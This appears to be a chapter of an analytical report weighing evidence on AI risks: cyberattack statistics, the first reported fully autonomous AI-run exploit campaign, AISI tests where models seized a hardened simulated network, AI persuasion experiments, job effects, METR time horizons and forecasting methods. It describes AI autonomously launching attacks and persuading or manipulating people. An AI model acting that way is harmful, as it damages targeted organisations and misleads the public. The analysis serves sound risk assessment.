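The figures for 2026 are consistent with an AI effect but do not prove one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's finding that disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, which adds to the number disclosed. In August, Google also counted 22 "zero-day" exploits, which use a flaw before any fix exists. The monthly average was 8 in 2025 and 11 in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous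 cyberattack*, so August may have been an unusual month. The number of published exploits is an even worse measure. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, many of them probably written by AI.

### The 77% and the 80–90%

The Safety Report's account of cyberattacks contains an incorrect figure. Bengio and colleagues write that in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software by the organisers. That was the combined share for all seven finalists, which Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time had found 54 of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, so the combined share in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*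 (2025) is 86%.

The Safety Report's summary of key information adds that the system ranked in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That ranking can't be from this contest, which had 42 teams in its semifinal and seven in its final, all with automated systems. It probably comes from another competition.

Researchers can calculate what share of planted flaws was found because they know how many there are, which they never know for the flaws in ordinary software. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, but no one can calculate a percentage for these because nobody knows how many others they missed. The 86% also doesn't measure what a language model can do alone. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what crashes it.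 The winner scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, but most of the differences in score came from systems malfunctioning. Two of those systems probably failed because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space.

The other figure comes from a real intrusion. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. How many more intrusions the same team could run depends on how much of the work was already automated. If people had previously done all of it, the team could in principle run five to ten times as many. But hackers automated much of their work long before language models existed. If ordinary tools had already done half of it, the human share would have fallen from 50% to between 10 and 20%, and the gain would be two and a half to five times. The percentage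 also doesn't measure damage, which can range from none to the ruin of a company whether an intrusion is automated or carried out by hand.

### The first reports of autonomous attacks

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. They attributed this to AI systems' failures on long sequences of steps. The systems lost track of what they had done, ran irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in September the group had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

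In November, Google's analysts found an unsecured server running a system that combined several language models. The system compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human approval. The attack works only against organisations that have not yet installed the update. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first attacker her group had identified automating the whole sequence to gain unauthorised access.

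The damage is less clear. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the system's own attacks had obtained the data. The data could have come from other break-in scripts that the operator kept on the server.

Two other cases from 2026 each provide strong evidence on a different point. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that the decoy they used did not run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the agent's makers intended but not whether it worked. In August, a campaign against users of the print software PaperCut reached hundreds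 of organisations, beginning four days after the software's flaws became public. The campaign certainly had victims, but AI's role in it is only likely.

The FBI is more worried about who can now carry out attacks. It warned in an alert, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), that one freely available AI tool lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

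These cases are probably not a fair sample, because more careful attackers would be missing from the record. Google's analysts say today's tools "trade stealth for velocity", so they leave traces that make them easier to catch, and the November case came to light because the operator left a server open. The Safety Report's statement about autonomous attacks is out of date, at least for recently fixed flaws, but nobody yet has a usable estimate of how common such attacks are or how much they cost.

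### Carrying a test result over to real networks

Laboratory results advanced faster than evidence from the field. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models then beat the faster trend, but that AISI warned none of these results showed how models would perform against defended company networks. AISI's simulated networks at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

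AISI has since built harder tests. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a route for them to find. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The better model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

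A reader can apply such a result to real networks by listing how the test differed from them and asking whether each difference makes the result too high or too low.

| Difference from a real attack | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' safeguards | Overstates what ordinary users can do with these models |
| No security team was watching or responding | Overstates success |
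| One standard protection for passwords was off | Overstates success |
| A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position | Overstates success |
| The models only had to obtain one administrator's password data | Overstates the damage, since a real attacker has more to do |
| No person guided the models, and budgets were limited | Understates what a skilled attacker with AI could do |
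| Many real networks have weaker protection | Understates success against them |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |

One difference can outweigh all the others, so counting the rows won't settle the question. A good security team might stop every attempt, but many organisations don't have one.

The judgement therefore needs somebody who knows what real networks are like. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who helped review the test network's design, wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices his centre commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's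 Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh's conclusion is better founded than one based on the test alone because it also draws on knowledge of common weaknesses in real networks, but it leaves open whether the share is 1% or 40%.

### Persuasion is strong in experiments

For persuasion, the laboratory evidence is unusually good. Bengio and colleagues collect experiments in which researchers asked people how far they agreed with a statement or believed an answer, showed them AI-written text or let them talk to a chatbot, and measured the change. Four of them are:

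| Topic | Participants | Change after AI | Change after humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, conversation | 76,977 | 12 points | No comparison |
| Policy issues, written text | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda, written text | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Trivia questions, conversation | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

The largest is a study that AISI published in *Science* in December 2025. Its average shift of about 12 percentage points could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot. Many of them may have stayed on the same side of the question, so the average does not mean that 12% of people changed sides.

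The studies measure change in different ways, so it is safer to compare AI with humans within a row than to compare rows. AI was about as persuasive as people on policy, and slightly less persuasive than real covert propaganda. Only the experiment on trivia, where few people hold deep convictions, shows a large advantage for AI, so a claim that AI is twice as persuasive as humans would rest on that experiment alone.

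Later studies have strengthened the evidence that AI can persuade people. Bengio and colleagues had found that AI could match human experts in written text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison to live conversation, where AI did better than the experts. Another weakness of the earlier research was that nearly all studies measured opinions rather than behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. It measured this partly by whether people signed a real petition, which is much easier than changing a vote.

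According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most experiments concern public policy and use Western samples, and they don't track how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Much of the measured effect seems to come from the facts a model supplies, and if those facts are true, many people would call this informing someone rather than manipulation.

### Why field evidence on persuasion is weaker

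Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory or more effective there than human manipulation. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found few signs that people shared the operations' content widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classed as AI-generated. This figure comes from an industry source and counts only content that someone both flagged and recognised as AI-generated, so the true share is probably higher.

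The writers suggest three reasons for the gap. The first is the cost of distribution. Researchers pay participants to read a message or hold a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get people's attention, which often costs more than producing the message. If a chatbot moves people by 12 points but only one in every 1,000 voters talks to it, the average voter moves by 0.012 points. This makes it plausible that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion, as researchers cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans* argue.

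Competing messages also reduce the effect. In most experiments a participant hears one side, but a voter in an election hears several, and if all parties use AI, some of the effects will cancel out. People are probably also harder to persuade about an investment, a vaccine or a friend than about a survey question, because being wrong can have serious consequences for them.

One field result fits this explanation. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, complaints written with AI were an estimated 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Much as in an experiment, somebody has to read the complaint, and there may be no rival message. People who use AI to write complaints may also differ from those who don't, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

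AI may be affecting elections even though the field evidence is weak. A one-point shift could decide a close race and would be very hard to detect among everything else that influences voters. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further than the evidence when it wrote that persuasive AI content was "contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity". Experiments support its claim that AI makes such content easier to produce, but they can't show that public trust has fallen as a result.

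### Two kinds of evidence on jobs

Studies of AI's effect on employment appear to conflict. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. They also cite American research that found employment in AI-exposed occupations fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts.

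The best-known figures for young workers come from an analysis of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives their result as a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) gives it as 13%, probably from a different version of the study. The fall is relative to other workers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that jobs were lost. If employment stayed flat in exposed jobs and grew by 19% in the comparison group, the relative fall would also be 16%.

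Both sets of results can be true because the youngest workers are a small part of the workforce. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, of whom 8,000 are aged 22 to 25, a 16% fall in that age group would remove 1,280 workers. If the number of older workers grew by 1.4%, that would add 1,288. A study of the whole occupation would then find almost no change in employment, even though new graduates would have a much harder time getting hired.

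The data source also matters. In separate work, Chandar reported no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Such a survey reaches few people in any one age group and occupation, so it can easily miss a fall that payroll records would show.

### Exposure is not adoption

Most of these studies measure exposure, which is how many of an occupation's tasks AI could technically perform or assist with, rather than adoption, which is whether people actually use it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed. Adoption is much more uneven, with reported use in the United States ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

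Researchers use exposure because they can work it out from lists of job tasks, whereas data on adoption by occupation are scarce. But every employer in an occupation gets the same score, so an accounting firm that has rebuilt its work around AI is rated as exposed as one that bans it. The scores can also be out of date. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an index from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

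Most exposed jobs also involve working at a computer, and many are in industries that hired heavily in some years and cut back in others. In a study based on exposure, a rise in interest rates that hit software companies would look like an effect of AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* warns about this, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states a rival explanation in its title. ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began before it existed, though it could have made the decline worse.

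Measuring AI adoption solves some of these problems but creates others. Growing firms may be quicker to buy new tools, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is. A survey of workers who use AI also leaves out people whom firms decided not to hire.

It is also unclear how employers use the time AI saves. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* points out that they may get the same output from a smaller junior team, or keep the team and do more work. It cites a customer support study in which an AI assistant helped beginners far more than experienced workers. That could make beginners better value to hire, or mean that a firm needs fewer of them. Among freelancers, demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, but demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

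The evidence for a fall among young Americans in exposed occupations is fairly good. The evidence that AI caused most of it is not.

### A procedure for partly present risks

A panel can make judgements like these easier to check by writing down four things: the trend, AI's share in it, the mechanism that could enlarge the harm, and the observation that would show enlargement. In December 2026 the entries might read:

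| | Cyberattacks | Mass persuasion | Young workers' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Rising counts, and a first autonomous case | Steady influence operations, with no measured shift in opinion | Relative fall in exposed US occupations |
| AI's share | Real but unmeasured | Unmeasured, probably small so far | Disputed |
| Mechanism | Models that anyone can download catch up with today's best | Distribution becomes cheap | Agents do junior work reliably enough for firms to shrink teams |
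| Observation | More successful break-ins per 1,000 organisations | Votes or purchases shift more in a randomly chosen group that received AI messages | Firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't |

The mechanism should be specific enough to have a date or a size, and for cyberattacks it has both. AI companies can close an attacker's account, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 AISI found that leading downloadable models were about four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models to match the two OpenAI models during 2027.

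Better models are probably the slower way for AI's persuasive influence to grow. In one study, each tenfold increase in training computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasiveness. At that rate, adding another 12 points would take more than four million times as much computing power. Cheaper distribution could increase AI's influence much faster. TechRadar reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to run thousands of fake personas through more than 100,000 accounts. Companies are also starting to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations, which already have an audience.

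New observations should avoid the flaws in the data behind the original trend. A count of reported attacks would rise again if detection improved, so it would be more useful to survey a random sample of organisations every year with the same questions. For jobs, researchers would need to link payroll records to the date each firm adopted AI, then check whether junior hiring fell only after that date.

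A panel should also decide in advance what evidence would count against its forecast. For example, if downloadable models reach the expected level in 2027 and the rate of successful break-ins has still not risen by the end of 2028, the panel should lower its estimate of the danger, even if laboratory scores have kept rising.

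## Using forecasts and scenarios

Once a panel has described how a harm could arise or grow, governments want to know when it might happen and how likely it is. A panel can extend a measured trend, describe several possible futures without choosing between them, or ask experts to estimate probabilities. Extending a trend works best over short periods, when researchers have measured the trend in the same way for years. Scenarios are better for testing whether a policy would work under very different conditions. Panels fall back on expert estimates when there is no trend to extend and a government still wants a number.

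### From half an hour to eight hours

The 2026 Safety Report uses all three. The main trend it tracks is the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take human professionals. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI can complete 30-minute tasks with an 80% success rate, and that this length doubles about every seven months.

Going from 30-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks takes four doublings (to one, two, four and then eight hours). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that put the doubling time at four to seven months.

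| Doubling time | Time for four doublings | Eight hours, counting from August 2025 | Eight hours, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 28 months | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| Four months | 16 months | December 2026 | June 2027 |

August 2025 is probably a fairer starting point than the report's publication date, because the 30 minutes describes models from 2025, such as GPT-5.

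An unclear starting point can badly distort a forecast. The Safety Report's summary of key information says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while its main text says roughly 3,000-fold. The report doesn't explain the difference, but at its growth rate of fivefold a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five.

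### What a time horizon measures

The task lengths come from METR, which calls them time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success.

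An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, so the average would be useless to someone whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

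Many jobs also require far better than 80% reliability. Bengio and colleagues report that AI can complete tasks of about 2.5 hours with 50% success and tasks of 20 to 30 minutes with 80% success. If the 80% figure is 30 minutes, then making tasks five times shorter raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. On METR's type of curve, reaching 99% success, or odds of 99:1, would take about 3.3 fivefold cuts from 2.5 hours, leaving tasks of about 45 seconds. This figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

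### The latest measurements

Since the Safety Report's data, the time horizon has grown faster than either doubling time implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is 2.6 doublings in the nine months from August 2025, or one every three and a half months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same test.

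Eight hours was then only 1.4 doublings away. A model would reach it in late October 2026 if each doubling took four months, or in about February 2027 if each took seven.

It is hard to check whether a model has reached a time horizon of eight hours, because METR has few reliable tasks of that length. METR (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times. The horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the eight-hour date by about five to eight months.

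Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted partly to the easier range could make later progress look more automatic than it is, but models still got through much of the harder range quickly.

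Individual forecasters have had trouble predicting how fast AI capabilities improve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning that a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

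In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

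### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The tasks have answers that a computer can score, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It says its task times are closest to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would usually finish sooner.

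Company data now allow a partial comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

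At 80% reliability, the task lengths are far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for work inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 20 to 35 months if both improved at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

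A government can reasonably use the trend to predict next year's benchmark results, but it also needs data from offices to predict what AI will do there. So far, the best office data come from companies that sell AI.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

The OECD developed four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues summarise in the Safety Report.

| Path | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
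|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks quickly that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct errors, but struggle to learn new skills | Reasoning methods don't carry over well to new fields, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
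| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer with little supervision | Training runs keep growing, and new methods overcome current weaknesses | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and revise their own strategic goals | Research breakthroughs combine with growing help from AI in developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

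Bengio and colleagues call all four OECD paths plausible, give no probabilities and say there is little agreement among experts on which is most likely. The division into four paths is no reason to give each a 25% chance, to treat a middle path as the safest guess, or to give fast progress even odds because two of the paths describe it. The OECD could have divided the same range of futures into three paths or six. The historical parallels show what each path might look like, but the fact that airliner speeds levelled off is not evidence that AI progress will.

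The scenarios are useful for testing policies. Suppose a government plans to require a person to check every AI decision on welfare claims. On the first path, people would be reviewing most AI output anyway, so the rule would add little work. On the fourth, the checkers might be slower and less accurate than the AI system, and the rule could become a formality. The government can see that the rule needs a review date without knowing which path is more likely.

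Readers can also compare the paths with new evidence. Mythos Preview's result suggests that by May 2026 AI had roughly reached the first path's description of 2030, at least on benchmark tasks. A month of work, about 160 hours, is 5.7 doublings beyond that result. If the benchmark trend continues, AI would reach that level between April 2028 and September 2029, soon enough to match the third path. But the third path describes professional work in general, where Naam's figures suggest much slower progress.

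All four paths describe what AI can do, not how much harm or good it does. Bengio and colleagues note that healthcare systems often need three to five more years to adopt AI that already matches human accuracy in research settings. An official planning for unemployment or fraud would need separate assumptions about adoption.

### How a Delphi procedure works

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements from experts. One of the oldest methods is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A typical procedure runs like this:

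1. An organiser writes questions with a deadline and an outcome that people can check later.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, without names.
4. The experts answer again, and those far from the middle explain why.
5. After two or more rounds, the organiser reports the median (the middle answer) and the spread.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, and for anyone to change their mind without embarrassment. The main weakness is that people may move towards the middle because others are there, so a narrow range in the last round shows agreement but not necessarily accuracy.

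The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar two-round design with 77 people: 30 biosecurity specialists, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with accurate records on past questions. The participants predicted the results of the trial in which beginners attempted laboratory work with and without AI. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of those estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

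Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. In the trial, AI had helped less than most of them expected. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Because participants received the results and the forecasts together, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the results and how much from seeing the forecasts.

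### Six years of progress in two

The Safety Report also cites a pilot survey on whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

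The median expert gave a 20% chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance.

The Safety Report adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but that figure is only for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so the superforecasters ended up close to the experts.

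One person could shift either median by several points, because with eight people the median lies midway between the fourth and fifth answers. METR says that the experts don't represent the field, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a probability of more than 18% and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. That gap did not close when they assumed a threefold acceleration in AI progress.

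In November 2026, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the increase in speed to AI. This doesn't settle the pilot's question, which was about a threefold rate for AI progress generally, on a different measure. Outsiders also have little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

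To meet the pilot's deadline, a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026, so the acceleration would have to be under way already or start almost immediately.

### AI and the risk of an epidemic

The most detailed forecasts for a single danger come from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, who questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then asked how particular advances in AI and particular safeguards would change it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

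| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

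The experts gave the 1.5% figure for an imagined world in which AI passed the test, so it doesn't show that the risk rose to 1.5% when AI did pass. They may have assumed that a system able to pass could also do much else. Later in 2025, after AI had passed, the institute asked its 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, and their median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because they were mostly different people and their question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. But it suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical breakthrough can differ a good deal from what they believe once it has happened.

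The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how well the safeguards would work together. A government that quoted it as a two-thirds reduction in risk would be wrongly presenting that judgement as an experimental result.

### Timelines, and how wording changes them

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming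 this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

News stories tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the "if so". The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). By the same reasoning, the implied chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate because medians from two questions don't combine exactly.

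Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours, so the experts' forecast implies that the length of task AI can complete would take at least 18 months to double, a sharp slowdown from the recent trend.

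The Forecasting Research Institute also measured how views had changed since the summer of 2025, using a scale of technological importance on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of these respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

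Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by anything except the wording.

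The survey's questions on extinction had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers were asked only about disasters of this kind caused by an inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower set of disasters can't be more likely than the wider set that includes it. The extra detail probably made the danger easier to imagine.

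The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the expert panel after critics objected to how it treated a question that asked people to predict their fellow panellists' later verdict. Because of the question's wording, an answer of 30% could mean either that the respondent was certain 30% of the panel would call progress rapid or that they gave rapid progress a 30% chance.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

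The largest exercise on extinction was the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, 169 forecasters, including 89 superforecasters, took part between June and October 2022. They spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding. The median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

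Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. In Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a government which restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who disagree. They see only three ways to do so:

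- Past cases can supply a rate, as car accidents do for insurers, but nothing that has happened resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- A theory can supply a rate, as physics and the record of small impacts do for large asteroids. No such theory exists for technological progress and politics.
- A forecaster can ask for trust on the basis of judgement. The tournament's participants gave detailed reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that these were mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

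They think a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because skill at predicting elections, for example, may not carry over. They also compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion under another common rule.

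Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and most of the events are fairly likely. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. More simply, if someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Exaggerated forecasts of rare events can therefore be detected if there are hundreds of comparable events. There are none for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds, but because of this lack of comparable events rather than the scoring rules.

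Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also penalises forecasters infinitely for giving zero to something that then happens, but hardly at all for saying 1% when the true probability is far lower. They set aside reasons for underestimates, partly because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

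A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that the same uncertainty applies to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since that is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. If nobody can justify an estimate of 3%, it is hard to see how anybody can justify that claim. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also work if the risk is high.

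Others defend assigning probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the danger were small or too costly to reduce, and that stating a probability at least lets people dispute that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle. They object to basing costly public decisions on these particular numbers, but are happy for companies and academics to keep forecasting.

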